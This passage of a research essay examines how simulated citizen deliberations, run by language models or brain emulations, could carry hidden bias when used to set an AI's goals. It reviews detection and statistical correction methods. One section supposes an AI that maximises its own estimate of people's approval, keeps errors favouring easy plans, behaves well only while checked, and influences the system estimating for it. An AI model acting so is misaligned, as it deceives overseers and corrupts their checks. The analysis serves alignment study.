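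These studies simulated people answering surveys alone, and Cummins warns against assuming that the findings carry over to simulations in which agents interact. Simulating a deliberation involves all the same choices and adds more, such as speaking order and stopping rules, so there is no obvious reason to expect the results to vary less. The Korean housing question, where the verdict depended on the model, also suggests that results vary with such choices.

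### Value judgements in the details of a model

Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether such technical choices contain moral judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they do. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its specifications. Heather Douglas has applied the argument to choices made during research. One test may raise many false alarms and another may miss many real cases, so choosing between them requires judging which error is worse. Philosophers call this problem of weighing possible errors *inductive risk*.

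Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let decision makers judge, by their own values, whether that probability is high enough to act on. On this view, a climate scientist reports the chance of a flood and a government decides whether to build a flood wall.

Eric Winsberg replied that complex computer models make this division of labour impossible. The philosopher Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs his argument in four premises:

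1. The best methods calculate the probability of a future change in climate from the spread of results among today's climate models.
2. That spread depends on choices that people made while building the models, such as which physical process to add next and how to represent it.
3. Evidence often does not settle these choices, and social values fill the gap, because people consider some errors worse than others and some predictions more important.
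4. Scientists cannot work out how each choice affected the results and correct for it.

If the premises are right, the reported probabilities contain value judgements that nobody can remove. Jebeile and Crucifix (2021) discuss a related risk, *epistemic inequality*, in which models become more accurate about the matters their makers' values led them to prioritize.

A doctor who knows that a test gives many false positives can allow for that when interpreting a result. Winsberg's fourth premise is that climate scientists can't do the same, because a climate model contains decades of choices by many people, and the effect of each one depends on the others. No single scientist understands enough of the model to correct for them all.

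Parker thinks the argument exaggerates the influence of values, for two reasons. First, modellers may add one process before another for practical rather than moral reasons, such as already having the code, knowing more about the process, or following a leading group. Second, scientists can report uncertainty more coarsely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for any probability from 66 to 100%, and slightly different modelling choices would seldom move a finding out of such a wide category.

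An older reply to Jeffrey still applies to coarse estimates of uncertainty. Any such estimate is itself uncertain, so a scientist who publishes one has implicitly judged that the remaining doubt does not matter. Whether it matters depends on what would happen if the estimate were wrong. Parker reports this reply without fully endorsing it, and raises the possibility that scientists who have done their best to describe their uncertainty have no further duty to weigh the consequences.

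### How far the comparison with climate models holds

Premises 2 and 4 apply to simulated deliberations at least as well as to climate models. Someone who builds a panel from a commercial language model inherits thousands of decisions about training data and human feedback, most of which the company has not published. Even the company could not say how each decision affects the panel's verdict on housing.

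Parker's point about practical reasons is a good answer to the claim that modellers' values influence climate predictions, but it matters less here because a verdict can be biased without anyone's values being involved. A builder may use three rounds of discussion because an earlier study did, and the number still affects who wins. Majszak (2025) argues that scientists also fill gaps with tacit knowledge and intuition, and that these are as subjective as value judgements. A builder's sense that a persona "sounds right" is one such intuition.

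Coarse reporting would help more. A panel's result could be reported as "between 40 and 65% support" instead of "53%", and that range could cover the results from many different settings. But an AI that must either adopt a policy or leave it alone still needs a rule for ranges that include 50%.

Jeffrey's division of labour is harder to apply here because the deliberation is supposed to provide the values. When a climate scientist reports a 60% chance of a flood, the government can use its existing views about floods and taxes to decide what to do. When a builder reports a 60% chance that people would approve of a plan after long reflection, somebody has to decide whether 60% is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to adopt a plan people would reject, which is part of what the reflection should determine. People today could set the threshold, for example by requiring 95% before any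 irreversible step. This would be a sensible precaution, but their present values would then decide the uncertain cases.

Climate modelling differs most clearly from simulated deliberation in how it can be tested. Climate modellers can't yet observe the end of the century, but they can check their models against daily weather and past changes in climate, and the laws of physics limit what a model can do. A model that represents clouds badly, for example, will put rain in the wrong places. These checks constrain modellers' choices even if they don't settle them all. Builders of simulated deliberations can check short discussions against real panels, but nothing comparable constrains their choices about a century of thought. For such long deliberations, their only remaining check may be whether the verdict seems sensible.

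### Selection by plausibility

Checking whether a verdict seems sensible can introduce a bias called *selection by plausibility*. Suppose a simulated panel recommends something that surprises its builder. The builder looks for a fault and finds one, since every simulation has faults. Perhaps the personas were too short, so the builder lengthens them, runs the panel again, and keeps making changes until the verdict looks reasonable. If the first verdict had looked reasonable, the builder would not have examined the personas. Although each change may improve the simulation, the procedure as a whole leads back to what the builder believed at the start.

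A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a builder can choose among many defensible configurations, and that their results follow a bell curve centred on the share of people who would support a policy after reflection, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The builder believes that 55 to 70% of any sensible public would support the policy, and tries configurations at random until one gives a result in that range.

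| Support among people after reflection | Chance that a configuration looks reasonable | Average number tried | Average support reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 23 | 60% |
| 45% | 20% | 5 | 61% |
| 60% | 38% | 3 | 62% |

Across the three cases, true support for the policy varies by 30 points, but the reported figure varies by only 2. Most people would oppose the policy in two of the cases, yet the report always shows a comfortable majority in favour. Almost all of the information about true support is in the number of configurations tried, which builders rarely publish. Reporting the average of the first 23 results instead would typically give a figure within about 3 points of the truth.

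The builder in this example has not lied or chosen the direction of any single change. Readers would find the result convincing, especially if they share the builder's expectations. Selection can also happen without repeated runs. If ten teams each run one panel on the same question and only those with believable results publish them, the literature will contain the same bias.

An implausible verdict can be evidence that a simulation is faulty. A simulated panel that recommends torturing people for amusement has almost certainly gone wrong, and its builder would be foolish not to look for the fault. This reasoning holds whenever builders have better reasons to believe the verdict is wrong than to trust the simulation. But they can learn from a simulation only when they are prepared to accept a surprising result, and on such questions they would accept only one answer.

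Indirect normativity is meant for cases where present views aren't good enough and someone must work out what people would think after reflection. A builder in 1700 whose simulated panel called for the abolition of slavery would probably have looked for an error in the simulation. Fixing the settings before seeing any verdict, as published protocols and blind tests require, would stop builders from choosing settings that give the verdicts they expect, though the settings would still influence the result.

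### When the AI that acts also does the estimating

In Christiano's design, the AI estimates the verdict it will act on, so the AI rather than the builder chooses most of the shortcuts. It decides which participants to model closely, which arguments to follow to the end, and when its estimate is good enough. Sealing does not limit those decisions.

Suppose an AI is considering whether to build a motorway through a valley. It models people's concerns about money and travel time in detail because it finds them easy to predict, but it uses a rough average for their attachment to the valley, which it finds harder to predict. That average leaves out the strongest feelings, and the estimated panel approves the motorway. The AI sent the panel no message and did not mean to mislead anyone, but its shortcut influenced the verdict, which the seal was supposed to prevent.

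There is a serious argument that this problem corrects itself. Arbital defines the AI's goal as maximizing the expected value of U, people's considered judgement of the result. A false belief about U does not change U, so an AI that really has this goal gains nothing by fooling itself and has a reason to find its mistakes.

The value of a better estimate can be calculated. Suppose building the motorway is worth +1 if people would approve of it and −1 if they would not, and doing nothing is worth 0. An AI that puts the chance of approval at 60% expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from building. If it could learn the true answer first, it would build only when people approve, and would expect 0.6. Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.4, and the AI should be willing to give up as much as that for a better estimate.

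Suppose the rough average has made the AI too confident, and it puts the chance at 95%. It expects 0.90 from building at once and 0.95 from checking first. The check is worth only 0.05, so if checking would lower the payoff by 0.1, the AI will not check. If an unbiased estimate would have been 40%, building at once was worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and checking first was worth 0.4, so the check was worth 0.6. The AI has a reason to reduce the errors it suspects, but a shortcut that biases its estimate can also make checking that estimate seem unnecessary.

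Searching through many plans makes this worse. If 100 plans are all worth 0, and an AI's estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 2.5, all of it error. With 10,000 plans the figure is about 3.9. In effect, the AI selects the plans that its model of people overrates most, much as the builder in the earlier example keeps the configuration that gives a pleasing result. An AI that knew the typical size of its errors could correct for this by discounting high estimates, and in this example it would rightly conclude that all the plans are worth 0. But it would have to know how its estimates err on questions that nobody can check.

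The argument also assumes that the AI's goal is U. Training might instead produce an AI whose goal is a high value of its own estimate of U. That AI would benefit from an error that makes an easy plan look good, so it would have a reason to keep the error or enlarge it. Both kinds of AI might behave identically while people can check the results.

The optimistic view is therefore right about deliberate self-deception in an AI with the intended goal, but it gives much less reassurance about mistakes that the AI does not suspect. Having a separate system make the estimate would take the choice of shortcuts away from the acting AI. But if both systems had learned from the same data, they might share the same rough average of how people feel about the valley. The acting AI would also then be able to gain by influencing the system that makes the estimate.

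## How bias could be detected

A builder can check a simulated panel for hidden bias by comparing it with people, or by changing something in the simulation that should not matter and seeing whether the verdict changes. Each method catches errors that the other misses.

### Comparing simulated panels with real ones

The most direct test uses deliberations that people have already completed. The builder gives the stand-ins a real panel's question, evidence and starting opinions, lets them deliberate, and compares their verdict with the panel's. The stand-ins should respond to their own earlier turns, because predicting each turn from the real transcript would prevent errors from building up as they can in a full simulation.

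Comparing a simulated panel with one real panel is not enough to detect bias. If 100 people drawn at random from an evenly divided public vote on a proposal, the result typically misses 50% by about 5 points, so a 5-point gap between the simulated panel and the real one may be due to chance in who was drawn for the real one. Suppose the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 12 points. A builder would then need about 45 real panels for an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 5 points at the 5% significance level, and about 280 for an average bias of 2 points. At Leike's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars a panel, even 45 would cost millions.

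*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies a different kind of audit, recommends that auditors first decide on the smallest bias that matters, then calculate how many cases they need to detect it and collect that many. If a smaller audit finds nothing, the paper recommends reporting it as underpowered, meaning that it would probably have missed a bias of that size.

Test cases should include human panels that hardly changed their minds. If the only test cases were panels known for reversing their opinions, a simulation that always changes its mind would look accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues had language models repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that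 had not been significant in people.

A simulation can also match real results more closely for the wrong reason. In one version of the Korean reactor test, Jang and colleagues added a line giving each agent the first answer of the real person it represented. Final support for the reactors moved closer to the real panel's 59.2% in all six models, for example from 36.9% to 51.8% in Claude-Haiku-5.5. But for 30 to 49% of the agents given such a line, it contradicted their answer after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100% of those agents ended on the side the line named. The improvement came mostly from agents following the added line.

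When judges cannot tell simulated text from human text, this shows only that the text looks human, though some researchers treat it as evidence that the simulation is valid. Ratings of quality are not much more reliable. Two of the Korean researchers scored how well each of 105 turns justified its claims, and their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies rated them 1.95.

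### Known results and renamed cases

A language model may have read about the panel it is simulating, and could then match the verdict from memory. Hullman and colleagues explain that a good score on some scenarios is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones if the model trained on the scenarios in the test. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found only one that compared models with people on new scenarios. The surest remedy is to use panels that met after the model's training data ended, or a model whose training data are public.

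Another remedy is to define the full set of questions in advance. Manning and Horton drew scenarios at random from such a set, used some to choose the best prompts, and measured accuracy on the rest. A city could list 300 planning questions, convene real panels on 60 chosen at random, and divide those 60 in the same way. The accuracy estimate would be valid for the 300 even if the model had memorized some of them, but it would not apply to other questions.

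Renaming is an easier check for cases that are already public. Jang and colleagues changed "Shin-Kori units 5 and 6" to "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date, and replaced nearby place names with descriptions such as "a village near the site". If a simulation matches the real panel under the real name but not under the false one, the match may have come from the model's memory of the case.

Renaming can leave identifying details in place. The Korean summaries still mentioned an earthquake in Gyeongju, a particular geological fault and exact construction costs, so a model might have recognized the case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports a similar failure in tests of explanations. Researchers had replaced category names with labels such as "Class_1", but the explanations could reveal which category each label stood for. The paper recommends measuring how much information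 leaks this way.

Asking a model whether it recognizes a case is an unreliable check. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 178 obscure real items, such as supplements, food additives and small organizations, with invented items that had similar names. For example, psyllium husk, a plant fibre, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". Personas written to know little about the subject rated both items from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked these personas directly about 24 of the real items, with 96 questions to each of two models, none claimed to know any of them. But the personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones. Part of this gap may come from the names, which were not perfectly matched, and no people did the same task for comparison.

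Among items with a bad record, household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their counterparts and brands scored 0.63 points above theirs, so the average difference was only 0.08 points. Simulated panels also lean in different directions on different questions, so an audit that averages over all subjects may miss large biases. Auditors should report results for each subject separately.

Renaming can also remove too much information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from financial texts. The models predicted much better from the original texts than from anonymized ones, and the researchers found that knowledge of later events did not explain the difference. Anonymizing had removed names and numbers that the models needed to interpret the rest of the text.

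The same ambiguity affects the Korean result. Under the false name, initial support for the reactors fell by 4 to 26 points in five of the six models. The real name may have reminded the models of the panel's recommendation, or it may have supplied ordinary facts about the plant that the real citizens also knew. A builder could separate these explanations by adding the ordinary facts, but not the recommendation, to the renamed version. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites evidence from Sarkar and Vafa that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not completely remove the influence of later events.

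### Raising the detail step by step

Engineers can check a simulation even when they have no real case to compare it with. To calculate the drag on a car, they divide the surrounding air into cells, then halve the size of the cells and repeat the calculation. Suppose that three successive grids give drag coefficients of 0.348, 0.312 and 0.303. The change between grids has shrunk from 0.036 to 0.009, a quarter of its previous size. If every further halving cuts the change to a quarter again, the remaining changes add up to 0.003, and the result will settle at 0.300.

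Brain emulations suit this method because they can be built at different levels of detail. Support for a policy might be 61% in a panel emulated at level 4, 54% at level 5 and 53% at level 6. The seven-point drop would show that the ion channels or chemical modulation added at level 5 matter for this question, while the one-point drop would suggest that the chemistry added at level 6 matters much less.

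But a settled result can still be wrong. A finer grid brings the engineers closer to the solution of their equations, but those equations may leave out something important about the real car. All three emulated panels might have the same dull simulated body and the same population averages in place of damaged tissue. The 53% would then be the settled verdict of people with those faults. Engineers also have mathematical reasons to expect changes in their result to shrink at a known rate once the grid is fine enough. Nobody has such a theory for brains, so level 7 might move the result to 41%.

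With language models, builders usually add more information to the persona. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes a large test by Peng and colleagues, which compared digital twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes.

| What the twin knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Full persona, with the person's answers to some 500 questions | 0.748 |

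Accuracy barely changed when the twins were given more than demographic facts, and the average correlation between their answers and the real people's was only 0.20. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests a reason. Twins with full personas answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the real people, so the models apparently made little use of the additional information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a separate analysis of the same collection of twins, which found an accuracy of 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A builder can check whether a model uses the extra information by giving a twin somebody else's answers. If the twin's accuracy hardly changes, it did not depend on the person's own answers.

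The form of the information about a person may matter more than the amount. In the 2026 version of the interview study by Park and colleagues, agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's answers to a national survey 83% as accurately as the people themselves did, against 74% for agents given only demographic facts. More information does not always help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that richer personas helped some models and hurt others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that longer texts about a person could destabilize a model's answers to a personality questionnaire.

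Details that a model invents about simulated people can make a simulation worse. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with personas that contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. A model then added income and occupation, then political views and tastes, and finally free descriptions. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 US presidential election, the census personas came closest to the real vote. As the model wrote more of the persona, the simulated vote moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the model had probably seen those results in training. A builder could notice such a drift without knowing the real result, and it would be a good reason to distrust the personas.

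Comparing different models at the same level of detail has the same weakness as refining one of them, because the models may share a flaw. If six models each got one verdict in five wrong, independently of the others, all six would be wrong together on about one question in 15,600. All six were wrong about the Korean reactors, the only case in that study with a real panel. Their errors are therefore probably not independent, and their agreement on another question would be much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent models.

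### Controls inside the simulation

The simplest control is to ask the same question again without any discussion in between. Jang and colleagues set the models to minimum randomness for these questions, yet 5 to 30% of the answers still changed, depending on the model. Unless builders allow for this, they will attribute to the discussion changes that would have happened anyway.

Comparing debate with the sealed monologue tests whether participants affect one another, and on average the two gave nearly the same results. Jang and colleagues also ran each monologue twice to measure noise. With GPT-6-sol, a room's debate differed from its monologue by 0.32 agents more than the two monologue runs differed from each other. On the question about environmental penalties, the excess was 1.2 agents out of six. Debate therefore changed the results in individual rooms, though the changes partly cancelled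 out in the averages.

In a swap test, the builder exchanges labels that should make no difference. For example, a simulated panel might choose which of two towns, Northfield or Southfield, gets a hospital. The builder then runs it again with the names swapped and the facts unchanged. If the panel picks "Northfield" both times, it is choosing by name. Real people might have the same preference, but few would want to keep it after reflection, so the test needs no real panel for comparison. The test works only for features that are irrelevant to the question. It cannot detect a bias between cost and fairness, because these are different reasons that people may properly weigh differently.

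### Planting a known bias

An audit that finds no bias is reassuring only if it would have found bias if there were any. Researchers can test an audit by deliberately giving a model a known fault and checking whether the audit finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases, including one related to race. The auditor is an AI agent that starts with ten examples of the model's behaviour. Three show the bias, two have the patient's demographic feature swapped, and five are ordinary questions. The researchers matched the rate of medically correct answers across the examples, because the auditor might otherwise have found the bias just by studying the wrong answers. For the race bias, they also added random ethnicities to the ordinary questions,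 so that a mention of ethnicity was not a clue. Another model scored the auditor's conclusion against a description of the planted bias, and the researchers averaged the scores from three attempts.

A builder could do the same with a deliberation. Suppose simulated participants normally give way to an argument about cost in 40% of exchanges. The builder trains one copy to give way in 45%, then gives auditors that copy and an unaltered one without revealing which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditors would need about 1,500 such exchanges from each copy. They would need about 385 for a bias of 10 points and about 38,000 for a bias of 1 point. Auditors who cannot find a planted bias of 5 points should not certify that a real stand-in is free of a bias that size.

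Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones, which may be spread thinly over many topics. Auditors may also miss a bias because of how they search. *Distill to Detect* (2026) advises its AI auditor to ask short, isolated questions, because earlier conversation can hide a subtle bias. That may work for a model that favours one product, but a deliberation might have a bias that appears only in long conversations. Builders should therefore also plant biases that begin late, for example after the fiftieth round.

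### Fixing the protocol before the verdict

All these tests lose much of their value if the builder chooses the settings after seeing the results. Cummins compares this to a familiar problem in psychology, where Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 that undisclosed choices of method can greatly increase false findings.

Before running the simulation, the builder would publish a protocol naming the stand-in, the personas, the stopping rule, the number of runs, the measure of a good match and the smallest gap that counts as failure. Somebody else would keep the real panel's verdict secret until the simulation had finished, and the builder would then compare the simulated verdict with the real one. Each real panel can serve as a blind test only once, because a builder who fails, revises the personas and tries again on the same panel has started fitting the simulation to it.

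The builder can expose a bias already in the settings by committing to many configurations and reporting all the results. If 10% of the defensible configurations would flip the verdict, a random sample of 40 has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them.

### Which tests suit which stand-ins

| Test | Brain emulation | Trained predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New panels of real people | Possible, but a destructive scan leaves only the person's past record for comparison | Works well, because the builder can keep some panels out of the training record | Works if the panels met after the training data ended |
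| Renaming | Needed only if the person had heard of the case | Unnecessary if the builder knows the whole training record | Needed for any published case |
| More detail | Works well, since the levels are defined | The builder can add training examples instead | Weak, because the model may make little use of a longer persona |
| Re-asking and sealed monologue | Informative, but isolates someone who may be able to suffer | A monologue is meaningless if the predictor gives a verdict without a discussion | Works well and costs little |
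| Planted bias | Means deliberately damaging a mind | Easy, by altering some training examples | Easy, by further training |

Swap tests work for all three, provided that the question has features that are irrelevant to the answer.

### The limit of comparison with people

Simulations can be compared with people only on deliberations that people can finish. Suppose a simulation has passed every such comparison, and someone makes a copy with an added rule that participants gradually stop caring about future generations after the ten-thousandth round. The copy passes too, because no real panel has met for that long. After a simulated century, the two might reach opposite verdicts on how to store nuclear waste, and no comparison with people could determine which verdict is right. Since a builder could make such a copy of any simulation, passing these tests can never prove that a century-long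 verdict is correct.

The argument does not cover tests that need no human answer. For example, a builder who can run the simulation for ten thousand rounds can swap the names of two towns at the end and find a fault that no short test would have revealed. But simulated participants who had stopped caring about future generations would pass this test too.

The argument might seem to apply equally to every science that makes long-range predictions, since they all have the same problem. Astronomers, for example, predict the Sun's future with some confidence, although nobody has watched a star for five billion years. Three replies draw on the methods of such sciences.

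**Trends across length.** A builder could measure the bias in short and longer deliberations and extrapolate. Suppose 64 real panels meet for one hour and another 64 for three eight-hour days. If the gap between simulated and real panels has a standard deviation of 12 points, as before, the average bias at each length has a standard error of 1.5 points. Three days is 24 times as long as one hour, but a century of eight-hour days is about 12,000 times as long as three days. Even if the bias changes by the same amount with each tenfold increase in length, the estimate for a century has a standard error of about 7 points. If the measured bias were zero at both lengths, the bias after a century could still be 14 points in either direction. The estimate would be even worse if the bias suddenly started to grow later. Trends are more useful for rejecting a stand-in, because a gap that widens between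 one hour and three days is a good reason not to trust the stand-in for longer.

Researchers could test the inner workings of an emulation separately, just as astronomers trust their predictions about the Sun partly because they have tested the physics of its interior separately. They could compare simulated connections between neurons with those in living animals over months to see whether both change in the same way. The extra rule in the copy would then show up as something that no real neuron does. This is the strongest of the three replies, but it applies mainly to emulations. It is also less able to detect a slight error repeated in billions of connections, since each connection could pass its own test while the combined effect grew over the years.

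Language models have no parts that correspond to a person's neurons. The closest comparison in Hullman and colleagues' review is a study by Binz and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on psychology experiments. The fine-tuned model's internal activity was more closely related to people's brain scans than the original model's was. This suggests that the model and the brain carry some of the same information, but not that they would reach the same conclusions after a century of deliberation.

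Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to detect a feature in a model's internal activity. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* gives a formula for how many test texts an audit with probes requires. At the usual error rates, an audit needs about 33 texts if the best possible probe can tell a biased text from an unbiased one in 75% of pairs, and about 820 if it can do so in only 55%. More complicated classifiers do not help when only a few of the texts carry the bias. A probe might find the copy's extra rule if the auditor knew what to look for. But even a probe that shows exactly how a model represents future generations does not show how much people would care about them after a century of thought.

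Scientists routinely prefer the simpler model, so they would reject a copy that is the original plus an arbitrary rule. This is a good reason to ignore rules invented to make a point. But the more complicated model is sometimes the right one. For example, a builder who preferred the simpler emulation would leave out the slow remodelling of connections between neurons, and panels lasting a few days might not reveal the mistake.

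Simplicity is even less help in choosing between two commercial language models that have billions of parameters each and were trained on much the same text, because nobody can say which is the simpler account of a particular person. If their predictions matched for every panel ever held but differed for a century of deliberation, the builder would have no good reason to prefer either prediction.

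## How bias could be bounded

A verdict is safe to act on only if the bias is too small to reverse it, but a builder who has detected a bias may still not know how large it could be on the question that matters. Suppose a builder compares 20 people with their stand-ins and finds no statistically significant difference in support for a plan. If people and stand-ins disagree a quarter of the time, the margin of error is about 22 points, so the stand-ins could still overstate support by 20 points. A builder who compared 10,000 people with their stand-ins could be almost certain that the stand-ins overstate support by 2 points, but this would hardly matter if 80% of the stand-ins were in favour. The builder needs a *bound*, a figure that the bias does not exceed, either for certain or with a stated probability.

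### Correcting stand-ins with a small human sample

The best-understood way to bound the bias is to ask some real people the same question and use their answers to correct the simulation. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this that works with any predictor, including software that predicts protein shapes.

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents would favour a new bridge after each had studied the plan alone for three days. It runs stand-ins for 100,000 residents, and 62% of them are in favour. The city also picks 400 residents at random, pays them to study the plan for three days, and runs a stand-in for each of them. Let Y be a person's vote, with 1 for the bridge and 0 against it, and let f be the vote of that person's stand-in. With N stand-ins in the large group and n matched cases, the estimate is

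corrected share = average of f over the N stand-ins − average of (f − Y) over the n matched cases

The term after the minus sign, the *rectifier*, estimates the stand-ins' bias. The 95% confidence interval is the corrected share plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

In the 400 matched cases, the person and the stand-in disagree 104 times. In 72 of these only the stand-in favours the bridge, and in 32 only the person does. The stand-ins therefore overstate support by (72 − 32)/400, or 10 points, and the corrected share is 52%. The variance of f − Y is 104/400 − 0.10² = 0.25. Since N is so large, the second term under the root barely matters, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 points. The interval runs from about 47% to 57%. The simulation showed a clear majority, but after the correction it is unclear whether most residents would favour the bridge.

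If the city repeated the exercise many times with large samples, at least 95% of its intervals would contain the true share. This holds however bad the stand-ins are, because poor ones only widen the interval. But the basic version assumes that the 400 residents and the 100,000 come from the same population, and that nobody trained the stand-ins on the 400 residents' answers.

The guarantee holds, but in this example the stand-ins barely narrow the interval. If 208 of the 400 residents (52%) favour the bridge, their answers alone also give an interval of 47% to 57%. All 104 disagreements widen the interval, including the 64 that cancel out in the bias. With only 56 disagreements, 48 in one direction and 8 in the other, the bias would still be 10 points, but the margin of error would fall to 3.5 points. Without the stand-ins, the city would have to ask about 770 people to get that margin.

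*PPI++* (2023) adds an adjustable weight on the stand-ins, where 0 means relying on the people alone and 1 means applying the full correction. If 62% of the matched stand-ins also favour the bridge, the best weight is about 0.5. This narrows the interval to about 48% to 56%, as if the city had asked 520 people instead of 400, but it still includes 50%.

### How much language models have added

In tests with language models as survey respondents, the gain has usually been smaller than that. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to three questions from large American surveys: how many calories people eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used 100 people's real answers for the correction and compared the results with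 the full surveys. The table gives averages over the three questions.

| How the model simulated people | Error without correction | Error with the adjustable weight | 100 people were worth, with full correction | 100 people were worth, with the adjustable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 35% | 3% | 63 people | 102 people |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86% | 3% | 57 people | 101 people |
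| Given demographic facts | 56% | 4% | 68 people | 104 people |
| Given personas based on past answers | 51% | 5% | 64 people | 107 people |

With the full correction, the model's answers added so much noise that the city in the example would have done better to ignore them. With the adjustable weight, the best result was on the calories question, where combining 100 people's answers with the model's was as accurate as asking 114 people. The chosen weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of the accuracy came from the 100 people.

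Hullman and colleagues report a similar gain for moral judgements, from a study in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone.

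Stand-ins have been more useful for deciding how many people should answer each question. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight for the stand-ins' answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of the 133 in another. Correction with the adjustable weight reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second. They then trained a model on past surveys to predict, from a question's wording, how much variance the stand-ins would leave, and assigned more people to questions with higher predicted variance. This raised the total reduction to about 11% in both datasets. Their rule makes the number of people proportional to the square root of the remaining variance, so a question with four times the variance gets twice as many people.

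A builder also has to divide human answers between training and correction, because reusing training answers for the correction invalidates the guarantee. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Anyone who trained a model on recordings of real panels, as Leike proposed, would have to hold back other panels for the correction.

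### Groups, refusals and panels

A correction that is accurate for the whole population can make the figures for part of it worse. Suppose stand-ins overstate support for the bridge by 20 points among drivers and are exactly right about bus users, and the city has equal numbers of both. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from both figures leaves support 10 points too high among drivers and makes it 10 points too low among bus users. In the calorie data, such a correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction also changes only the total, as Krsteski and colleagues note, so the simulated people still give the same biased answers, and if they go on to debate the plan, they start from those opinions.

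People who refuse to take part are a further difficulty, since few people can spare three days. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) distinguishes between simulating the wrong mix of people and simulating the right people but giving them the wrong answers. Weighting each group by its true share of the population can fix the first error, but correcting the second requires answers from real people. The paper's correction requires a record of everyone invited, including those who refused. In simulations, it kept errors small when recorded facts, such as age, explained who refused. When refusal depended on the answer a person would have given, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. The city's interval could fail in the same way if opponents of the bridge are too busy or too angry to attend. The paper's procedure includes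 the option of abandoning the simulated panel when the conditions for using it do not hold.

Deliberation also reduces the number of independent cases, since people in the same panel influence each other. If the 400 residents met in 50 panels of eight, and the stand-ins' errors within a panel had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow from 4.9 points to about 7.6. For an outcome that only a group can have, such as whether it reaches agreement, each panel is a single case. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the adjustable correction can do worse than the human sample alone when its weight is estimated from the data. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation between people and stand-ins is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 independent people but 0.24 for 20 panels.

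Bias estimates can be rough when each case is a whole group. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* compared human groups working on a logic puzzle with simulated groups whose members started from the same answers. In the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51% of the human groups and 85% of the simulated ones ended in full agreement, a gap of 34 points with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The human figure also depended on the scoring. Across all 100 groups, full agreement was 24% if silent members' last recorded answers counted and 57% if only members who had posted a message counted. The size of the correction therefore depends on which definition the simulation's builder chooses.

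### Many cheap runs and a few expensive ones

Engineers often face the same trade-off between a crude calculation they can afford to repeat and an accurate one they cannot. Multilevel estimation combines the two. *Multilevel neural simulation-based inference* (2025) describes the general setting, a series of approximations in which both the cost and the accuracy rise from level to level. If V₀ is the verdict from the cheapest stand-in and V_L the verdict from the most faithful one available, then on average

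V_L = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_L − V_{L−1})

The builder estimates each term separately. V₀ needs many runs, but each takes little compute. For each difference, the builder runs the same panel at both levels with the same evidence and, where possible, the same random events. Most of the noise is then the same in both runs and cancels out, so a few of these compute-heavy pairs are enough.

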